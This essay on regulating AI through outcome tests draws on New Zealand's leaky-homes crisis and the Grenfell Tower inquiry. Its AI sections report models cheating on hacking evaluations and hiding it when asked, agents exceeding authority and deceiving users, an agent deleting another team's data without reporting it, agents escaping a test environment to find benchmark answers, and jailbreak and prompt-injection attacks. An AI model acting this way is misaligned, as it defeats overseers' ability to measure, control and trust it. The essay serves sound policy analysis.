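Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, expect AI performance tests to suit only narrow uses. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes. The outputs of concern from general-purpose models may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that regulators could set a minimum standard for software that reads medical scans, because people already measure how well humans do it, but that most human activities have no agreed measure. Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer management-based rules. The firm then faces the difficulty, because it still has to find out whether its model is dangerous.

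Suppose a rule required that a model give no serious help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The criterion would have to define "serious" relative to what a search engine would provide, and specify whether the person helped is a novice or a trained chemist. Evaluators cannot run the decisive experiment of letting someone try to build the weapon, so they measure proxies.

One of these is how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, covers 54 models and gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent and had a chance *p* of success, the chance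 of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance would pass one half after about 50 attempts on the first model and about 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each refusal, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account.

The tracker's figures also do not show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. A model that refused every question about chemistry would score perfectly, so a rule based on this figure alone would repeat the mistake made with the medicine bottles.

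Tests can also miss what a model will do under pressure. A clean result may mean that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks create a false sense of security. In Gray Swan's public contests, where participants could adapt their attacks as they went, they broke all 50 of the AI agents they targeted. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or running code.) They produced 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, about one for every 25 conversations. The contests are evidence about missed weaknesses, not missed knowledge of weapons, but in both cases testers can report only what they manage to draw out.

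A good test result can also become outdated. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an assessment of several severe risks, examines the "mis-evolution" of agents as they expand their own memory. A measurement taken before an agent changes in this way may be a poor guide to the agent people later use.

### Cheating on tests of skill

Tests of hacking ability have about the clearest criterion in AI safety. The evaluator hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a computer system, and the model passes if it returns the flag. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had all cheated in such tests, and that most would not admit it when asked.

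*最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"; 茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives the detailed figures. AISI counted an attempt to cheat whenever a model went beyond the task or broke its rules, for example by searching the internet for a published solution, attacking a system that was not a target or probing the evaluation software for the answer. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent. Neither reading the models' written reasoning nor asking the models exposed every case. AISI checked the published capability results by hand so that cheating would not distort them. It cautioned that cheating does not necessarily imply intent to deceive.

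Without such checks, the distortion can be large. Dreadnode, a security company, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that under the ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, an analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one hacking benchmark. NIST had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that its search tool could have missed others.

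Counting a cheated pass as a success overstates what the model can do, while counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Understating a model's abilities is the worse error when deciding whether it is too dangerous to release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that many metrics mislead because they measure a system's outputs but not how it produced them, and observes that the EU's AI Act regulates performance through proxy metrics of this kind.

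### Goals against the operators

A rule might also require that a model not pursue goals against its operators, the people or companies running it. This outcome is the hardest to turn into a criterion because nobody can observe a goal directly, so evaluators look for conduct that such a goal might produce, including deception, interference with monitoring and cheating.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several sources, including METR's own evaluations. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in 5 it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is reassuring about these cases, but the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody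 noticed.

Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker measures cheating by AI agents. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

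The score is the share of runs in which a model cheats, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The rates for the two Google models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that a developer can do a good deal to reduce cheating. The test has a usable criterion and a method that works before release. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

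The cheating rates are weakest as a predictor of behaviour in other settings. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives this view some support. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the study found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, so a high rate is a bad sign.

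A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, and in 125 runs a rate of 0.8 per cent is a single case. A test this small cannot reliably detect far rarer behaviour. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model turns on its operators less than once in a million runs would take about three million realistic runs without a failure.

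Even that many runs would prove little if the model could recognise a test. Volkswagen's engines behaved well in the laboratory because their software detected the test, and language models may be able to do the same because they are trained on a great deal of text about AI evaluations. In the hacking studies, models acted as though they knew they were being tested, and some looked for flags in the evaluation system's own files. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents that search for those answers have in some sense recognised that they are being tested.

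Anthropic has investigated the problem in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Its investigation is listed in the reading for Wilson (2026), *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast on benchmark cheating. Looking for answers is different from behaving well only under observation, and the incidents above are not evidence of the latter. But a regulator could not rule out such behaviour by running more of the same tests. It would need evidence from ordinary use, as the EPA would have needed measurements from the road.

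### Outcomes that officials can test well

Some AI outcomes, such as resistance to known attacks, come much closer to clause B1. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. In a contest that Gray Swan's *Latest News* described in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted all of them.

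This outcome meets the three conditions because the harmful event is small, visible and repeatable. A tester can see whether the agent sends the password to the attacker in a simulated office with no real password. The test can use the same text that a criminal would, so few assumptions are needed to apply the result to real use. The tester can also repeat the test after every change to the model. Zou found that between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so an attack that works on one company's product is worth trying on its rivals' products.

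A regulator could therefore write a tight rule, such as a maximum success rate for a specified set of attacks. It would have to publish the criterion but keep the attacks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to resist those attacks but not similar ones. Developers might object that they cannot prepare for a test they have not seen, although the regulator could release old attacks as practice material. The rule would cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of, so someone would have to keep collecting new ones. Otherwise, the test would soon measure resistance to methods that attackers had abandoned.

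## Design freedom and the capacity to check it

Even a good test needs someone to run it, and the work grows with the variety of designs submitted. Design freedom is the range of designs and combinations of designs that a rule allows. Verification capacity is the staff, skill, time, access, test methods and authority a checker needs to find out whether a design meets the rule. New Zealand's 1991 reform greatly expanded design freedom. It also let private certifiers share the checking, but neither they nor council inspectors needed any specific qualification. For about a decade, builders changed how they made walls, and few of the people approving the walls were equipped to judge the result.

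### How walls lost their defences

The people who gave up eaves, cavities, flashings and treated timber each had reasons that made sense to them. Councils' planning rules limited how much of a plot a building could cover and how close it could stand to the boundary. Hunn and colleagues found evidence that developers on small city sites left off the eaves to fit more living space within those limits. The planning rules therefore encouraged a shape of house that the councils' own inspectors then had to judge.

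The case for sealing walls went back to the energy crisis of the 1970s, and the Building Act required new buildings to be energy-efficient. Manufacturers promoted monolithic cladding as waterproof and needing little maintenance, which would make a drainage cavity behind it seem a waste of money.

Sealant replaced flashings because it was cheaper and the official moisture document accepted it. A flashing overlaps the joint and sheds water by gravity, while a sealant keeps water out only as long as it sticks to both sides. Most manufacturers stated in the fine print that owners should inspect and clean coatings and sealants at least once a year. Hunn and colleagues found that most owners did not know this, and doubted that such upkeep was practical on a building of several storeys.

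Timber treatment was the last requirement to be relaxed. Producers had treated framing with boron salts since 1952, and for about 40 years the treatment was compulsory. According to Standards New Zealand's *Key historical dates for timber treatment regimes*, a new standard of 11 September 1995 allowed untreated framing if it was kiln-dried and its moisture content in service stayed at or below 18 per cent. The BIA cited the change in its acceptable solution for durability on 28 February 1998. Between those dates, a builder who wanted to use untreated framing was supposed to get it approved as an alternative solution, but afterwards councils had no reason to question it.

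The committee that wrote the standard had understandable reasons. Treated timber arrived on site wet, took time to dry and moved as it dried, pushing nails through the wall linings. The committee's chairman told Laxon in 2002 that everyone had seen boron purely as an insecticide, and that the industry assumed framing would not need protection from decay because it should not get wet. The committee did not consider the spread of monolithic cladding or the leaks already emerging in Auckland. Two members asked for the minutes to record their dissent. The BIA received only two public submissions when it later confirmed the change, and its chief executive said neither had mentioned rot.

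The committee chairman expected builders to adopt the new untreated timber gradually and use it with care. Instead it quickly took over the market, because treated timber could add as much as $4,000 to a builder's quote, and some builders used untreated timber even in exposed balconies. The Department of Building and Housing's *Dealing with timber in leaky buildings* confirms that homes built between 1998 and April 2004 often have untreated frames, and warns that decay in them is more likely to be severe and widespread. Brown rot, which is common in untreated pine, can quickly destroy the wood's strength even when it is not particularly wet.

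The limit of 18 per cent moisture was an outcome-based rule inside a prescriptive one, and it could be met only if the rest of the wall worked. The person choosing the timber did not control the cladding, the window joints or the eaves, and nobody measured the frame's moisture after the wall was closed. In March 2003 the BIA issued a directive that restored timber treatment for building approvals from April 2004.

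In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) describe a series of separate decisions that "progressively eliminated the lines of defence". In their account, people made these decisions at different times and for different reasons, relying more on expectations about weathertightness than on evidence. Even those who warned about a particular change did not fully foresee how it would combine with the others.

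A small calculation shows how careful people can end up there. Suppose a wall has four defences, each of which fails in one wall out of five, and water does serious damage only when all four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of damage is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Someone who proposes to remove one defence, and assumes the other three will stay, expects the chance to rise to 1 in 125, which may look acceptable. If three people each remove a different defence on the same reasoning, the wall has one left and the chance is 1 in 5. Each person's mistake was to assume that the other defences would stay. Real defences do not fail independently, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the mistake does not depend on them.

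### Products judged one at a time

The system for judging products encouraged the same mistake. An appraisal covered a cladding panel or a coating, not the finished wall, and Hunn and colleagues concluded that nobody adequately appraised what a product had to do as part of the building. Suppose a designer could combine each of the 26 or so cladding systems that the research association BRANZ had appraised with five kinds of window, four ways of finishing the joints and two kinds of framing timber. That makes about 1,040 different walls, and an inspector could not tell from the favourable appraisals alone which of them leaked.

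Hunn and colleagues also attributed some of the leaks to "multiple minimum standards". The official documents set a minimum requirement for each part of a building. A designer who met every minimum exactly would produce a legal building with no margin in one part to make up for a shortfall in another. The inquiry's final section also found that important parts of the Building Code were not sufficiently integrated, according to the BIA's summary in Scoop's *Final Section of the “Hunn Report” released*.

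Manufacturers abroad had thought about their products in the same way. The inquiry quoted a 1998 interview with David Fyfe, the head of an American company whose subsidiary made polystyrene-based cladding. Fyfe said that until 1996 the company had naively regarded its product as "just a component of the total building envelope" and left the builder to make up for one part's weakness with another's strength.

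New Zealand projects often had no such builder. Developers increasingly ran apartment projects through a project manager and many labour-only subcontractors, sometimes more than 50 on a large site. A window installer and a plasterer might work side by side, neither knowing how the other's product kept water out. One comment to the inquiry was that "no-one takes overall responsibility for the project anymore".

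The BIA had a stricter procedure, under which it could accredit a product and councils then had to accept it. By 2002 it had granted 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Several cladding makers had applied, but the BIA found their evidence insufficient and they let the applications lapse. They told the inquiry that the requirements were slow and costly to meet and brought no commercial benefit. They were right about the last point. Councils accepted an ordinary appraisal anyway, which was easier to get, so the stricter procedure was of little use.

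### The builders who kept to standard designs

The best evidence that design freedom mattered is that companies building standard houses in volume generally avoided the leaks. Most of them built more than 100 houses a year, in styles that Hunn and colleagues called "traditional" or "conservative", and buyers could walk through a show home first. The worst leaks the inquiry noted were in one-off houses and apartment blocks, which the same councils had approved.

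Repetition probably helped. A company that builds the same window joint hundreds of times will hear if it leaks and can correct the next house. Its workers know the details, as do inspectors who see the same drawings repeatedly. But the companies also tended to use the kind of designs that had kept out rain for generations. The inquiry did not count failures in each group or compare houses of similar shape, so we cannot tell how much repetition helped and how much simple shapes and proven details did.

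Under either explanation, the builders who used less of their new freedom did better. The law let builders choose whether to keep to proven designs, but it required no more checking of those who departed from them than of those who did not.

A standard design is not necessarily safe, because any fault in it is repeated in every copy. The 1995 timber standard applied to the whole country, so its error spread much faster than any single architect's could have.

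### The people who did the checking

Layton reports that, some years after the crisis, 69 councils were processing about 70,000 building applications a year, an average of roughly 1,000 each, and inspecting about as many buildings. The big cities handled far more than that, so a typical council elsewhere handled fewer and might see an unusual wall only occasionally. Zuccollo and Hensen thought councils may have lacked the expertise and capacity to match the liability they took on with each approval.

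Most inspectors had worked for years as builders or in related trades, and the private certifiers had similar backgrounds. This experience was valuable, but it was with older kinds of wall. Judging an alternative solution required more building science than most of them had, and no New Zealand university offered a degree directly suited to the job. Councils struggled to recruit, partly because the pressure and responsibility made the work unattractive. Salaries were at the lower end of what a new graduate in the industry could expect.

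Officials were also short of time, partly because fees were too low to pay for a check before cladding. Some councils measured their staff on how many approvals they issued in the minimum time and on the average length of an inspection, which the inquiry called "counter-productive incentives". Some councils and certifiers also believed that the BIA did not want any change in the process to raise building costs. Officials who had questions about an appraisal had neither the money nor the time to investigate it.

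Access mattered as much, because a wall can be inspected properly for only a few days during construction. The Weathertight Homes Resolution Service's *Kelleway v Insar* (2003), an adjudication on a single-storey house in what was then Waitakere City, shows how a council could inspect a house repeatedly and still not check the wall at the right time. The approved plans specified Harditex, a fibre-cement sheet, as the cladding, but the builders used stucco plaster. Between October 1996 and May 1997 the council inspected the foundation, the bond beam (a reinforced band that ties the base together), the work before the floor went in and the framing before the internal linings went up. It certified the house in June 1997 after a final inspection. The stages listed in the decision do not include one for the plaster or the window flashings before the plaster covered them.

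The owners noticed cracks and stains in late 1999. By 2003 the experts agreed that water was getting in through the stucco system, but disputed why. The adjudicator found that the plasterers had set the reinforcing mesh wrongly in many places. This was visible by then because the mesh had begun to rust through the surface, but at the final inspection in May 1997 the inspector could have seen only fresh plaster. Investigating afterwards was also hard because the owners could not afford extensive tests and did not want their house "knocked apart".

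Finally, a checker needs the authority to refuse. Councils had this authority on paper, but some people told the inquiry that inspectors who wanted to uphold standards were in conflict with local politicians who wanted to attract developers. Senior managers often had little interest in the building department. Private certifiers could not stop owners from moving in before a building was finished, and had to refer such cases to the council, which could not easily deal with them either.

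### Whether weak checking caused the leaks

Hunn and colleagues heard much criticism that councils and certifiers were not doing their job. They treated most of it as a reaction to the failure of the whole industry ("shoot the gate-keeper") and wrote that the checking was "not considered to be a fundamental cause" of the problem. Yet their report also lists a lack of effective supervision and inspection among the contributing factors, and in its final section, two months later, they judged that inspection practice had fallen short of what the law required.

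Other accounts were more critical of inspection. Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003) lists inadequate inspection processes first among the causes that the official inquiries identified. The NZ Herald reported that a parliamentary committee's 63 recommendations included tough new rules on inspection.

These findings are compatible. Inspectors did not design the walls, leave out the flashings or choose the timber, and the volume builders' houses stayed dry under the same inspectors, so inspection cannot explain why some houses leaked and others did not. But an inspector who recognised a bad wall in 1996 could have stopped the next one, and a council that refused a particular detail would have forced every builder in its area to change it. Weak checking therefore helps to explain why the same leak appeared in tens of thousands of homes rather than a few hundred. The inquiry's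 use of "fundamental" is accurate if it refers to how the defects originated, but misleading if it is taken to explain why there were so many.

The inquiry had another reason to be lenient toward councils. When a building failed, the courts tended to leave most of the responsibility with the council, and Hunn and colleagues wanted to show that designers, developers and builders shared it. Their point about blame was fair, but it does not show that better checking would have made little difference.

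The government thought its proposed reforms would add about 3 per cent to the cost of a new house. The inquiry put the average cost of a new dwelling at $138,000, so the increase would be a little over $4,000, about what a builder could save by using untreated timber.

### A model of the shortage

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what happens when designs arrive faster than anyone can check them. An office receives 1,000 designs a year, about the average for a New Zealand council. A proper check takes 20 hours, so the office needs 20,000 hours a year, but it has only 10,000. Ten per cent of the designs, or 100, contain a serious defect. The chance that a checker misses the defect after *h* hours of work is exp(−*h*/10), which is 100 per cent with no checking, about 37 per cent after 10 hours and about 14 per cent after 20.

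| Choice | Hours per design | Designs decided | Defective designs approved | Designs left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough staff (20,000 hours) | 20 | 1,000 | about 14 | 0 |
| Half the staff, full checks | 20 | 500 | about 7 | 500 |
| Half the staff, short checks | 10 | 1,000 | about 37 | 0 |

An office with half the staff it needs must either make applicants wait or approve more defective designs. If it keeps doing full checks, its backlog grows by 500 designs a year, and after three years a new applicant faces a three-year wait. If it shortens the checks, nobody waits, but the number of defective designs it approves rises from 14 to 37. Applicants complain about a queue and newspapers can report its length, but nobody complains about the 23 additional defective designs because nobody knows about them yet. An office that measures its staff on speed, as some New Zealand councils did,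 implicitly chooses shorter checks.

If each additional defect led to one house that cost NZ$270,000 to deal with, the average implied by PwC's estimate, the defects would cost about NZ$6.3 million in total. The missing 10,000 hours of checking would then have been worth paying for at less than about NZ$630 an hour. Layton's objection applies here too, because a repair bill ten years away counts for less than a salary paid today, but NZ$630 an hour leaves a wide margin. Fees stayed low because the builders and developers who paid them usually did not pay for the repairs.

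Extra hours help little if the checker doesn't know what to look for. Suppose an inspector who knows little about walls has a chance of exp(−*h*/40) of missing a defect after *h* hours. After 20 hours on each design, such inspectors would approve 61 of the 100 defective designs, while a skilled inspector would approve 37 after 10 hours. Hiring more inspectors with the same gap in their knowledge would have done little to prevent New Zealand's leaky homes.

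Standard designs save much of this work in the model. If 600 of the 1,000 applications use a design that the office has already checked thoroughly, an official might need two hours to confirm that each one matches. That takes 1,200 hours and leaves 22 hours for each of the other 400, slightly more than a full check requires, so the shortage disappears without new inspectors. Auckland City moved in this direction after the crisis. According to the NZ Herald, it began to inspect high-risk developments more often and to require more information on cladding, flashings and balconies. The main risk with a standard design is that a defect missed in the first check would pass in all 600 applications.

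### A shortage that showed as a queue

England made the opposite choice from New Zealand. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023 a developer has needed its approval before starting work on a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator assembles a team for each application, typically including a building inspector and specialists in fire and structure. Its target is to decide on a new building within 12 weeks.

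The regulator did not have enough of these people, and many applications were incomplete or did not show how the building would meet the rules. By 2025 decisions on new towers were typically taking around nine months, three times the target. The regulator did not approve buildings without proper checks, so the shortage was obvious. Developers complained and ministers intervened. The government set up a dedicated team for new buildings and, in January 2026, moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency.

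A queue is better than a failure nobody notices because it creates pressure to fix the shortage, but it still does harm. A House of Lords committee complained in December 2025 that the delays were also holding up work to make existing blocks safer, leaving residents in dangerous buildings for longer. Pressure to reduce delays can also lead to shorter checks.

Adding staff to one regulator may not be enough when a whole country is short of inspectors. In England, local councils and private companies both check building work, and the Building Control Independent Panel (2026) proposed new consolidated bodies to do this. New Zealand's reviewers had similar ideas, including regional hubs and a single national body, but Layton reported that the government had adopted neither. Pooling lets an inspector who understands an unusual type of wall check every such wall in the region, but it does not increase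 the number of inspectors.

### The people who check AI models

AI developers have more design freedom than New Zealand's builders had. No official publishes a standard design for a safe general-purpose model, so every model is in effect an alternative solution. A finished product also combines the model with instructions, memory, filters and tools such as a web browser, and customers combine these in ways the developer has never seen. Testing the model alone is like appraising a cladding panel without the rest of the wall.

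An AI product can also lose its defences one by one. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and limit what an agent can do without permission. One team may relax the filter because it blocks too many harmless questions and rely on the monitoring instead, while another team cuts the monitoring because it relies on the filter. AI companies won't necessarily make this mistake, but testing each safeguard on its own would not reveal it.

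The government bodies that might find such faults are small. In 2025 Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff, who also dealt with research, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 to establish the predecessor of CAISI. These bodies are the size of organisations just starting up, and the laws and bills of 2026 would give them much more work.

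Testing also takes longer than running the tests, because models cheat and someone has to read the records of what they did. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 1,518 records in Dreadnode's audit, reading them would take about 250 hours, and hacking is only one of the risks a regulator would have to cover. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

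The models also keep changing. In June 2026 American officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and by early December Gray Swan was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A thorough six-month evaluation would have described a model that the company had already replaced. A developer could greatly reduce the work by showing precisely what had changed since the last version, as a volume builder does when it alters one window in a standard house. But small changes in training can have unexpected effects, so an evaluator cannot safely limit the tests to what the developer meant to change.

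The AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while no official in California has the job of evaluating models. Elsewhere, access depends largely on what the developer agrees to. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model is like the final inspector in Waitakere City, who could see the plaster but not what was behind it. One who can also see the training records, the model's internal reasoning and versions without safeguards has a better chance of finding hidden problems. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside the companies would address the lack of access, although the evaluators would still need to know what to look for.

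The European Commission asked for the technical standards on high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. They were late, which helped to push back the duties that depended on them. As in England, the shortage was visible and officials responded by waiting. But an English tower does not go up while its developer waits, whereas companies could keep selling most high-risk AI systems while the checks were postponed.

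If the regulator had too few staff, the FRONTIER Act would lead to unchecked releases, because it lets a developer go ahead when the regulator does not answer in time, while the MONITOR Act would lead to delays. If the model above is a fair guide, the regulator is more likely to get the staff it needs under the MONITOR Act, because developers would have a reason to lobby for them, although they would also have a reason to lobby for easier tests.

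ARI expects the lasting shortage to be in the volume of checking rather than in competence. New Zealand had both shortages, and the model suggests that the difference matters. A regulator can solve a shortage of volume with money, private auditors or standard methods. If nobody yet knows how to find a certain defect, spending more hours on the existing tests will mostly produce more reports without finding it.

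### Proofs that a computer can check

The tools for checking also improve, so checkers need not always fall behind. The clearest example is formal verification, in which someone states a property of a program mathematically and proves that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step. Whoever wrote the proof need not be trustworthy or even competent, because a wrong step fails the check.

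Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic, working with Theorem, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found in the code.

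In the queue model, this advance reduces the hours needed to check a design rather than just adding hours to the office. A computer run replaces an inspector's 20 hours of work, and the chance of missing the defect that the proof rules out falls almost to zero. The advance also comes from the same technology that creates the extra work, so verification capacity could grow along with the models. A regulator might use such proofs for the software around a model, such as the barriers that confine an agent to its test environment or the program that controls who may copy the model's files. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why these barriers matter.

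A proof covers only the claim it proves. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof about a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or mistakes other than memory errors. It also depends on an accurate mathematical description of how the code runs, and it does not rule out flaws in the chip itself.

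A large language model is harder to check than a software library. Engineers can prove some narrow facts about small neural networks, but proving that a model will not seriously help someone make a biological weapon would require a mathematical definition of serious help, which nobody has. Similarly, nobody in the 1990s could calculate whether a wall would suffer "undue dampness".

The risk is that officials will again spend their effort on the questions they can settle. A developer could present a thousand correct proofs about its software, and an inspector with only a few days might accept them as reasonable grounds for approving the model that the software runs. A skilled person would still have to read the proven statements, work out what they leave out and ask how the verified parts behave together with the unverified ones, because the proof checker cannot do this.

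## Self-certification and checkers paid by the checked

The skilled person who reads those proofs must also be willing to report what is missing from them. That depends partly on who picked them, who pays them, and what they could lose by giving an unwelcome answer. In New Zealand in the 1990s, a builder could take plans to the council or to a private certifier, and both accepted technical opinions that the cladding makers had obtained. Today an AI developer runs most of the tests on its own models and usually decides which outsiders may run others.

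### Who chooses the checker and who pays

Under self-certification, the party that did the work declares that the work complies with the rules. A plumber, for example, signs a statement that the pipes in a house meet the Building Code. The plumber knows the pipes better than any inspector and can test each joint before a wall hides it. But the plumber also pays for fixing faults, so they have a reason not to look hard for ones nobody else will notice. Even honest people can be poor judges of work they have just finished.

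A private certifier hired by a builder checks the builder's work but depends on the builder for business. Suppose a builder brings a certifier 30 houses a year and pays $1,500 for each. A certifier who refuses one house may lose $45,000 a year in fees. Wrongly approving it costs the certifier nothing unless someone discovers the defect and traces it back to them. If that would cost the certifier $500,000, approval is cheaper whenever the chance of that happening is below 9 per cent. Few certifiers would reason so coldly, but the market can have the same effect because builders tend to go back to the certifiers who make the least trouble.

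An authority can remove this threat by assigning the checkers and paying them from a fund to which every regulated firm contributes, so that a checker has no client to lose. But a checker on a fixed fee earns as much for a careless check as for a careful one, so the authority has to repeat some of the checks and know enough to tell good checkers from bad.

The salaries of state officials who do the checking do not depend on pleasing any one applicant. But these officials may still answer to politicians who want more building, as some New Zealand inspectors did, or to managers who count approvals.

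### How an optional opinion replaced the official route

Hunn and colleagues found little difference between New Zealand's private certifiers and the councils they had to compete with, although one might expect competition to have made the certifiers worse. People in the industry liked having the choice and made much the same complaints about both.

Part of the explanation may be that competition put the councils under commercial pressure too. A council that insisted on inspecting walls before the cladding went on, and charged for it, risked losing applicants to a certifier who did not. Councils and certifiers also had the same gaps in knowledge, and the inquiry had no data that could separate the effect of those gaps from that of commercial pressure.

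There was little good evidence on such competition. *Competitive enforcement* (van der Heijden, 2008) reports that governments in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and parts of Europe had opened building control to private firms since roughly the 1990s. Yet among 2,794 articles published in five journals on the built environment between 1997 and 2007, van der Heijden found only 15 on building regulation that went beyond describing cases or good practice.

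The division of work between councils and certifiers also caused problems. The BIA approved each certifier for a limited range of work, and anything outside that range went back to the council. Many people were unsure whether a certifier could approve a cladding system that followed no official design. In such cases the certifier generally still inspected the construction and issued the final certificate, so one office could approve a wall's design and another could judge the built wall.

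Both also relied on what the makers told them. Councils increasingly asked for producer statements, in which designers, builders or suppliers declare that their own work or products comply. Hunn and colleagues reported that councils did this to limit their liability. A council that wants a statement mainly for its own protection has little reason to check whether it is true. Some councils also favoured letting experienced and "trusted" contractors inspect their own work.

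Cladding shows most clearly how a weaker check can displace a stronger one. Parliament had intended suppliers to get a product appraisal from a qualified organisation, such as BRANZ, a university or a consulting firm, only as a first step before applying to the BIA for accreditation. The law protected councils and certifiers from liability for accepting an accredited product.

But because councils accepted the appraisal by itself, a supplier who already had one gained almost nothing by going further. The supplier bore the cost and delay of a step that legally protected the council. Hunn and colleagues concluded that the appraisal had "usurped" the system Parliament intended, and that New Zealand in effect had no official system for approving building products.

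Any council could have refused to treat an appraisal as sufficient, but it would then have had to investigate the product itself or ask for an accreditation that no cladding maker had. It would also have faced complaints that another council had accepted the same appraisal. The BIA was better placed to act because it could have told every council at once that an appraisal was not enough.

The Act required the appraiser to have no "proprietary interest" in the product. That rule barred a manufacturer from appraising its own panel, but not from paying the appraiser. BRANZ drew about 40 per cent of its income from its parent body, which was funded mainly by a levy on building work, and it also worked for private clients. People told the inquiry they did not regard BRANZ as independent of commercial interests. The inquiry did not accuse BRANZ staff of bias, but it heard that appraisals relied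 heavily on the suppliers' trade literature.

A recent BRANZ certificate would state that a product, if installed and maintained as described, "will meet, or contribute to meeting" clauses of the Code. This can be true of a panel in a leaking wall, since the panel may help keep the wall dry while the window joint beside it lets in water. The inquiry considered that these qualifications removed most of the assurance, but inspectors treated BRANZ's conditional opinions as passes.

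### Tests and certificates at Grenfell Tower

A checker who relies on the manufacturer for information and business is also easy to deceive. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated how combustible materials had come to cover a 24-storey block of flats in London that caught fire in 2017. Its *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examines the tests and certificates for Reynobond 55 PE, a cladding panel made by Arconic, and two insulation boards, Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15. The inquiry blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these products.

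By early 2005 Arconic had test results showing that its panel burned far more dangerously when folded into a box shape, called a cassette, than when riveted flat. The Grenfell Tower inquiry found that Arconic concealed this. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a commercial body that certifies building products, gave the panel a certificate with a fire rating that cassettes, which contractors later used on Grenfell Tower, had not achieved.

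In 2014 Celotex had its insulation tested as part of a complete wall at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory. The wall included fire-resistant boards at critical points near the temperature sensors. It passed, and the test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found the laboratory complicit in this.

For years, Kingspan used a 2005 test of one wall containing an earlier version of K15 to sell the board for tall buildings in general, even after walls containing the newer version had failed badly. The British test assesses a whole wall, which New Zealand's appraisals did not do, but its result holds only for the wall tested. Kingspan presented that result as a property of the board.

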